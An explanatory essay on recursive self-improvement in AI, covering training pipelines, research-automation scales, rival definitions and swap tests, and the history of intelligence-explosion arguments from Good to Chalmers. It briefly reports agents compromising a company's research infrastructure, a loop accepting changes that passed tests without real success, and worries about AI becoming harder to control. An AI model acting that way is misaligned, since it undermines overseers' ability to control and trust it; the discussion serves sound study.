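# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it means, which parts of AI research would have to compound, and how it became a goal of AI companies

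## How AI models are built, and which steps AI could take over

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. Researchers at an AI company use a model for part of the work of building a new one. If the new model is better at that work, it can do more of it, or do it faster, when the company builds the next model. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that AI agents (language models that act over many steps with tools) already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute notes that RSI often means a loop that needs no human, though other writers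 use the term more loosely.

How much of the loop AI could take over depends on what the work consists of, and that takes some explaining.

### From raw text to a working agent

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, usually called weights or parameters, that determine these probabilities. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, gives the example of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, which has had versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

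Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. A training program feeds the model a batch of text, much of it from the internet, and checks what probability the model gave to each token that really came next. From this the program computes the loss, L, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability of the true next token. The loss is high when the model gave the right answer little chance. Calculus then shows which way to move each weight, w, to bring the loss down, and the program moves it a little in that direction:

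new w = old w − η · (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A pretraining run repeats this step a huge number of times. Training on poor text makes the model's predictions worse, so collecting and cleaning the data is a large job in itself.

All of this requires compute, the processing power that chips provide for training, experiments and running finished models. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens of text would need roughly 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Chips perform these operations by running kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one task, such as multiplying two matrices. An inefficient kernel leaves parts of the chip idle, which makes training slower and more expensive but leaves the resulting model much the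 same. Algorithmic efficiency is a separate measure of how much capability a given amount of compute yields. A training method that reaches the same test score with half the operations doubles algorithmic efficiency.

A pretrained model continues text and is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, a stage called post-training. They may use the same prediction method on a small, chosen set of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, its setting and its scoring rule make up an environment. For example, an environment might be a piece of software with a bug and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The score can come from a program, such as those tests, from a person or from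 another model.

Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes AI's part in the company's own research, uses SWE-bench as its example. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near 100% in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is "saturated", and developers can learn little from it about which of two strong models is better, so someone has to make a harder one. Teams also score small experimental models to choose between methods, and score the main model while it is still in training.

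The trained model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it in a harness, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command in the agreed format, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model responds with the next step. According to Anthropic, its staff began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, coding agents began editing whole files in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

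The feedback loop closes when companies use new models in their own AI research. They often do this before releasing the models to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A deployed model changes the code, data and methods that go into the next model, but does not ordinarily rewrite its own weights while it works.

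### Six phases of research work

The stages of training don't neatly describe the daily work at an AI company, because the same jobs turn up in every stage. Both pretraining and post-training, for example, need people to write experiment code. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, organised its list of the field's tasks differently. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modelled on O\*NET, the American database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the pieces. The ratings are judgements by Epoch AI's staff, who call them quite subjective.

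The table gives one task for each phase. The tasks for deciding, running and communicating come from Epoch AI, the tasks for designing and building come from Toner and colleagues, and the task for analysing comes from Anthropic.

| Phase | What it covers | A concrete task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Choose whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe |
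| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan an experiment to test a hypothesis |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch a training run and catch faults as they emerge |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, other people's work | Find out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark |
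| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo of the main results |

Coding and data generation belong mostly to the build phase, which covers both code and datasets. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. Kernel work is harder to place. Writing the kernel is part of the build phase, but somebody also has to specify which operation to speed up and on which chips, time the new version, and work out why it is or isn't faster.

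Evaluation is spread even more widely across the phases. Researchers choose what a benchmark should measure (design), assemble it (building), and then produce and interpret the scores. Toner and colleagues count benchmark design among the tasks of research scientists, along with forming hypotheses and allocating compute, and assign most coding and data collection to research engineers. They also describe "LLM-as-a-judge", a practice used across the phases in which a language model does grading that once needed a person. Companies use it on a massive scale to filter training data and to mark solutions to problems.

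AI's strengths do not correspond neatly to the phases. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents did well at those checks, which are part of running, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) considers AI already able to write research code, create datasets and optimise a set metric, and sees the obvious gap in completing whole projects from start to finish. The decide phase looks the least affected. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by Epoch AI's scheme and found growth in every category between January and August, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

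The scheme covers only the research itself. It leaves out raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware, and Toner and colleagues point out that the research depends on these. The scheme also describes how humans work. Epoch AI concedes that AI systems may never need to write each other memos, and that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's.

### One improvement, from idea to finished model

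In practice, the phases repeat in a cycle. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which coming up with an idea was quick and implementing it took much longer.

Suppose one kernel takes up 20% of the time in each pretraining step (the figures are invented). If a rewrite cuts that kernel's running time by a fifth, the whole step takes 4% less time, and a 100-day training run finishes in 96 days.

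Someone first has to pick this problem over others. An agent can measure which kernels use the most time and may well suggest the target. But the team also has to decide whether to spend the month on kernels at all or on improving the data instead, and OpenAI states that people still set such priorities. Anthropic likewise finds large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals, in engineering as much as in research.

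Someone then has to define success. Speed is easy to measure, but a rewritten kernel may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, so an engineer has to decide how much deviation is tolerable. After that, an agent can do a lot alone. Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. People set the goal and the measure of success, then give the model code that trains a small AI model. The model being tested has to cut the code's running time as far as it can, and the faster version must pass every correctness check that the original passed. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

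Real tasks seldom go so smoothly. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so people make decisions during the task as well as before and after it. The finished kernel must also get into the company's codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can go in. Engineers write less and less of the code themselves, but they direct and review the work.

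A kernel that is fast on a few chips may be slower than expected on thousands, so the team needs a larger test. That test takes compute that other experiments could use, and someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Other work can quickly fill any chips that become free. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

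When the results come back, a researcher has to judge whether the gain is real and whether it justifies the risk of changing the core training run, the very expensive run that produces the company's next main model. That run includes many such changes, and a fault in any of them can ruin it. OpenAI describes the whole process in similar terms: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that succeed. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

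Once the core training run starts, agents can monitor it for problems, but humans still decide whether to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, after its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

If none of that happens, the team gains the four days. But a faster kernel does not by itself make a model better at research. How much it improves the next model depends on whether managers choose to finish early, train on more text, or give the chips to other experiments. Post-training and evaluation follow, and then people decide whether to deploy the model. If they deploy it, even just inside the company, it becomes the agent that helps with the next kernel.

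## What counts as recursive self-improvement

By some definitions, the faster kernel is a small instance of RSI, because an AI helped make something that helps make the next AI. By others, nothing AI companies do today qualifies, because people still choose the problems and judge the results. So people can agree on the facts about a company's research and still disagree about whether it has begun RSI.

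### Full autonomy or any feedback

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that AI could not yet do this. The AI Security Institute similarly reserves RSI for the full automation of AI research, and uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a chain of AIs, each of which designs and creates a better one, whereas Anthropic's wording requires only one successor.

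Anthropic draws a strict line because a broader term would cover two of the futures it describes, which differ in what limits progress and in how hard AI is to control. In one, AI does most of the development work, but people set directions and judge results, so their speed still limits progress. In the other, AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. Control also becomes harder, since rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next. The Institute describes a more gradual version of this worry, in which each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI does a greater share of the work.

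Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term much more broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies RSI "very inclusively", from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. The gains don't have to explode; they may just multiply the speed of progress, or soon die out. One of Ord's minor examples of AI already contributing to AI research is its use to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices.

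Ord's broad definition suits his purpose because he is modelling when the feedback loop would produce explosive growth, and a definition that required such growth would assume the answer. Some of the dangers he lists also arise well before full automation. For instance, if AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, the gap between them grows even while people are still running the research.

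In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also take a broad view of what counts. They expect fully automated research to have the largest effects but argue that recursive improvement could take many forms. One is AI that curates or creates better training data for the next models, which they say is "plausibly already happening". They want researchers to track research automation and recursive improvement quantitatively, which is easier if recursive improvement is treated as a matter of degree.

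Nearly every AI company now meets the inclusive definition, so it can't be used to distinguish how far each has gone. Some writers therefore add a qualifier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in a June 2026 newsletter passage reprinted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). His "maximalist" version is an AI smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and his "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's essay, which Clark co-wrote and which dates from the same month, uses only the maximalist sense, so readers need to check which meaning is intended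 even in texts by the same author.

Another strict definition depends on what improves, regardless of how many people are involved. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who considers self-improvement recursive when it increases the system's ability to improve and not just its performance on tasks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that act in physical settings, likewise calls RSI "strict" when the improvement process itself also changes. Few of the systems it reviews meet this standard. A research group full of people could qualify under this definition, while a fully automatic training loop might not. Much of the confusion about RSI comes from treating the two strict definitions as one.

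### Scales in place of a single line

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, sorts 1,250 papers along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, deals with behaviour during deployment, as when an agent revises its output or edits its own harness. Another 340 deal with training, where a system produces data or rewards used to update its own weights. In 318 papers the system improves its evaluator, meaning whatever decides what counts as better, and in 139 it improves the research process. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

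The other axis is loop closure, or how far the improvement cycle runs without human decisions. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a test, a proof checker or another model scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review.

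Across this grid, the survey mainly distinguishes "bounded self-refinement" from "open-ended" RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, such as a set of software tests. Open-ended RSI also modifies the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, so no fixed standard remains outside the loop. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop. But the survey covers only published research, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish. The classification is also rough because it relies on keyword rules and one person's corrections.

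Chen, Wang and Qu point out that both of their axes take the objective as given, so neither records whether the system is still pursuing the right goal. They add that the axes don't show when improvements are part of one continuous development. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in recursion, because a system that improved its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method would appear only as entries in three separate cells.

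*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which 35 Chinese researchers posted in September 2026, grades systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that humans designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedy. At Levels 3 and 4, it also controls what the model is taught next and how the model changes once in use. At Level 5, it can also redesign the improvement process. The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5.

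The 5.9% figure doesn't measure sustained gains across successive model generations. The researchers still treat those as an open problem, and a paper can reach Level 5 without showing any. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system under those controls would not count as RSI under the AI Security Institute's definition, though it might well count under Yudkowsky's.

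Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 applies to individual research tasks. At 1, AI is occasionally convenient, such as for looking something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. The scale measures how much human work remains in each task, but not whether the result makes the next AI better at research. Epoch AI also leaves open which tasks AI would have to take over before an intelligence explosion could begin, so an average score across all tasks could mislead.

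*Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), an essay by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defines each milestone by how removing the humans would affect output, rather than by a list of tasks. AI research reaches *adequacy* when AI systems alone could make any progress, however slow. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed progress up. Computer chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds only overhead to a strong program.

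Cotra stresses that adequacy is separate from usefulness. Tractors would produce nothing without farmers, even though modern farms would lose most of their yield if they had no tractors. Similarly, AI agents could be adding a great deal to AI research and still get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks if all the humans left. Her best guess was that this described the agents of April 2026, although she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. She expects the moment when AI becomes adequate to be hard to spot, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could only just manage it.

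Her scale also shows a weakness in definitions based on autonomy. A group of AIs at bare adequacy could be fully autonomous, producing a successor with no human help, yet take far longer than a human team would. The companies' safety policies partly address this by adding speed or cost. According to The Rundown AI, one indicator for OpenAI's highest risk threshold is sustained improvement across model generations in one-fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

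### Four tests

These schemes measure different things, but four questions recur that together separate RSI from ordinary iteration: what changes, whether the change makes the improver better at improving, who completes each cycle of improvement, and whether the gain carries into the next one.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a compact way to write down one round of improvement:

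Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

At version k, Xₖ is the thing being modified, Φₖ is the feedback on it, and Iₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Recursive improvement changes I as well as X from round to round, whereas ordinary iteration leaves I the same.

**What changes.** The change might be to an answer, a model's weights, a harness, the tasks the model trains on or the improver itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, sort changes by their reach. A task-local correction affects only the current answer, while a persistent change also affects later tasks. A structural change alters the improver, and a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. Writers disagree about how extensive a change must be to count as recursive self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers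 on software agents now apply the term to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory around a frozen model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a stricter definition, under which the AI has to improve its own architecture, training process or underlying code, become meaningfully more capable, and then use the improved version to make further improvements. Few writers insist that the AI literally rewrite itself. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, the loop can run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together.

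**Whether the improver gets better.** This is the hardest test to apply, because a better product looks so much like a better producer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test. Researchers give the earlier improver and the later one the same starting system, S, and the same budget, B, and then measure the successors on tasks that neither improver used. The improver has got better only if

gain(I_later, S, B) > gain(I_earlier, S, B).

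It matters that the improvers being compared start from the same system, because late in a run the system has already changed. A large gain may then come from a better starting system, and a small one may only mean that the easy improvements have already been made. Some studies compare a whole run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This shows whether letting the improver change helped overall, but it doesn't separate the effect of the later improver from that of the system it worked on.

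Few studies run the full test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies, of which 90 describe their own systems as RSI. Among these, 26 claim a better improver and 23 of those report some related comparison, but only 4 compare earlier and later improvers from the same starting points with the same budget. The other comparisons have some value, but they can't support the claim that the improver got better, which is what makes the work recursive.

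Liu and colleagues report a positive result for MetaRSI-v1, a system that can update the policies it uses to change its data, harness and model. Starting from the same system with matched budgets, the improver with updated policies raised the score by 7.2 points in the second term, compared with 4.9 for the improver without the update. After five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. But the gain per term shrank for both improvers, and the budgets did not include the resources used to update the improver. A similar comparison for AIDE², in which one agent rewrites another that does research, was inconclusive, with the two improvers finishing at about 0.780 and 0.782.

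The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry contrasts a linear succession of improvements with RSI, in which each step yields "exponentially more improvements" than the last. MetaRSI-v1 had a better improver, but its gains shrank. Chen, Zhu and Zheng are right to treat compounding as a separate claim, one that needs repeated swap tests with growing gains. An AI can become better at improving without progress accelerating, and a definition that merges the two makes RSI look more explosive than it has to be.

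**Who closes the loop.** The July survey's categories (in the loop, on the loop, closed) cover most of this question, but it also matters where in the process the remaining people are. A person who approves a finished model has a different effect from one who picks every experiment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a research system can have high closure with substantial human participation, provided that people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. It appears to use "closure" to mean how much of AI's potential contribution makes it through the development pipeline. That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from autonomy and easy to confuse with the survey's "closed."

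*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts a system as a self-improvement loop only if the modified system becomes the base for the next round. Saving a change is not enough. In a robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the loop kept accepting changes to the robot's skills because they passed its tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. To show that gains accumulate, researchers need to score every retained round on a fixed set of tasks outside the loop, then rerun the whole loop to show that the result wasn't luck. Only 22% of the 90 RSI studies evaluated two or more such reruns.

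Each round of improvement can build on the last without the improver itself getting better. For example, a fixed training procedure might produce a better model in every round, starting each time from the previous model, while the procedure stays the same. It is also possible for a team to find a better improver but never use it, so that no further gains build on it.

### Five cases and a compiler

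The table applies three definitions to five cases, plus a compiler that compiles itself. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use the "full autonomy" definition, and Ord uses "any feedback". The swap test checks for the third, "better improver".

| Case | Full autonomy | Any feedback | Better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises its own answer | No | No, unless the answer feeds into AI development | No |
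| AI writes a faster kernel | No | Yes, if developers use it to build AI | Not from speed alone |
| A model trains on its own filtered outputs | No, if people choose the method | Yes | Only if later models produce better training data |
| A coding agent writes most of its own product code | No, while people direct and review it | Yes, if the product helps AI research | Unknown without a comparison |
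| An AI trains its successor unaided | Yes, if it also designs the successor | Yes | Only if the successor is better at making successors |
| A compiler compiles itself | No | No | No |

A model can revise its own answer by drafting a reply, criticising the draft and writing a better one. This loop can be closed, meaning that it runs without a human, but the weights and the harness stay the same, so the next user gets the same model. Liu and colleagues add that keeping the improved answer doesn't change this unless it alters something reusable. But if developers later train a model on the revised answers, the revision becomes part of how the next model is made, and on the inclusive view the feedback has started.

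An AI-written kernel persists, but it passes the improver test only indirectly. The AI that wrote the kernel learns nothing from it, and the saved compute may or may not go into a model that is better at research. People who call this RSI are pointing to a real part of the loop, but that part alone doesn't show that the rest exists.

Training on filtered outputs is the hardest of the five to classify. A method called STaR has a model attempt problems, keeps the reasoning that passes a filter, trains the model on it and repeats. The weights change, and each model produces the data for the next, so the gain can carry over. Liu and colleagues class such methods as persistent improvement of the model, a stage short of RSI, because the filter and the training rule stay the same in every round. But the model does part of the improver's job when it generates the data. If a later model's data trains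 the same starting model better than an earlier model's data did, something in the improver has improved, even though the filter and the training rule haven't changed. A swap test could show whether this has happened in a particular case.

The coding agent is the case closest to current practice. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. If some of this code improves the coding agent, and staff use the improved agent to write the next batch, that is feedback in the ordinary sense. It also fits Clark's prosaic version if the speedup compounds. It falls short of Anthropic's definition because people choose the goals and direct and review the work. The 80% figure is also weak evidence on the improver test, because it measures only who wrote the code, and much product code, such as a new settings menu, does nothing for AI research. To show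 that the agent had become a better improver, Anthropic would have to give an old and a new version the same starting system and budget, and compare the improvements they make.

Anthropic's definition requires an AI to design its successor as well as train it unaided. Design includes choosing the goals and experiments, which people still do today. An AI that launched and supervised a training run from a recipe written by humans would only be at Level 1 of the Chinese scale, however little help it needed. Now suppose an AI designs and trains a successor that writes better code and proves harder theorems but is no better at building AI. This meets the full-autonomy definition, and Ord would count it too, even if the gains then fizzled out. It fails the improver test, which would treat it as automated product development. The two strict definitions disagree most plainly about such a system,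 so anyone who announces one will need to explain which definition it meets.

Compilers show why self-reference alone isn't enough for recursive self-improvement. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a chip can run, and many compilers can translate their own source. If programmers add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 10% faster, the old compiler first translates the new source into a compiler that makes faster programs but still runs at the old speed. That compiler then translates its own source, and the result runs 10% faster too. This looks recursive because the change persists and the product of one round does the work in the next. But if the new compiler translates the same source again, it just produces another copy of itself. It translates faster but still can't find optimisations, so the programmers have to think of the next one.

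An AI that finds a faster kernel differs from the compiler in this respect, so Ord's definition can include the AI and exclude the compiler. A definition broad enough to include the compiler would also include any engineer who uses a computer to design a faster computer.

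## The idea in philosophy and theory, 1965 to 2023

The idea of machines that design better machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described a specific mechanism in 1959 and in 1965 named it the "intelligence explosion", a term still used.

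### Good's argument and the premise it left out

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. Laid out as premises and conclusion, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
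4. If people designed the first one, it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same in turn.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth line implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled it out. Good also called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition.

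The argument can fail at line 4, because a better designer may also face a harder problem if its predecessors have made the easy improvements. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, that each improvement is about as feasible for the machine attempting it as the last one was for its predecessor.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down can depend on how quickly improvements get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation is twice as good at design as the one before, and the first takes a year to build its successor. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second generation needs nine months, the third needs less than seven, and even an endless series of generations would take no more than four years in total. If each improvement is three times as hard as the last, the second generation needs 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even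 though every machine is smarter than its designer.

### Solomonoff's model of faster computing

Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, was one of the first to put such a feedback loop into equations. In his 1985 model, computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful, but the machines don't need to become more intelligent. Chalmers calls this kind of process a "speed explosion" and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

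Ord gives a simplified version. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI researchers take over the work of keeping that up. They run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series reaches infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. Eliezer Yudkowsky published much the same series in 1996, though he later disowned the argument from hardware trends.

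The original model is less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the same budget adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Twice as many researchers would halve it every two years.

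For any positive R, c becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has (R = 1). It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling costs.

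Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid somewhere before it, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He was open about the weakest assumption, that A stays constant, which is Good's missing premise in another form. It means that a community of a given size goes on halving the cost of computing every four years, however cheap computing has already become. Past gains had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. Ord notes that Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) has in fact needed more and more labour and capital to keep going. Modern growth equations include a term for this.

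### The Gödel machine

Even with cheap computing, a program needs a way to identify which changes to itself would be improvements. Solomonoff reported that the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, had failed to improve its own methods, and that Eurisko, a program that devised its own rules of thumb, had not found good ones for improving itself. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution, a machine that changes itself only when it has proved that the change is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it.

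1. Designers load the machine with a first program. This contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula for success that includes the cost of computing time.
2. While the problem solver works on its task, the proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the program, each with an attempted proof.
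3. A successful proof has to establish one particular theorem: the expected utility of making this rewrite now is greater than that of leaving the program as it is.
4. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. It may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Step 3 compares making a rewrite with leaving the program as it is, which includes continuing to search. The machine therefore passes up a small gain now if waiting for a larger one would be better. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

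This guarantee requires the machine to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many provable ones as well. Schmidhuber mentions an easy case, a rewrite that would double the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and take almost no time to carry out. Most useful changes to an AI system are much harder to prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding tools to a coding agent. Whether more tools help depends on how the underlying model was trained and what the task is, and no one has axioms from which to derive the answer. A testing tool that suits one set-up, for instance, may confuse an agent in another.

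The proof must also account for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, which *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) calls "extremely hard indeed". When that paper appeared, ten years after the Gödel machine was proposed, nobody had implemented one. Zhang and colleagues kept part of the name but replaced the proofs with benchmark tests, which other current self-editing agents also use. Tests are practical, but unlike proofs they don't guarantee improvement, because a change can pass a test and still make the system worse at something the test doesn't measure.

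### Putting the missing premise into words and numbers

Good's argument began with a machine already far above human level. In 2001, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that could start much lower. The program would be designed to understand and rewrite itself, so its makers would only need to get it to the point where its own improvements could take it further. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to this work. Chalmers later agreed that self-improvement could in principle begin below human level, but his clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence was humanity.

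*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the fullest reconstruction of the argument. It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

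Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a kind of machine and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give people more intelligent children. Machine learning plausibly is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

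The third premise is Good's. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine would be better than the last, but the endless series would add only about 21% to the starting level. With a steady 10% gain per generation, intelligence would reach a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations.

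Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible, and that gains may well grow from one generation to the next. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among humans. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is good evidence that ability matters, but weaker evidence about returns over many generations, because Turing was working on a problem whose easy parts were still unsolved.

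He considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor, either because people designed it to or because it saw that a successor would be against its interests.

The reconstruction applies to any capacity for which having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. It therefore doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which matters for current systems. Chalmers suggests programming ability, but other abilities would then rise only to the extent that they correlate with it, and he leaves open how far scientific or social problem-solving would.

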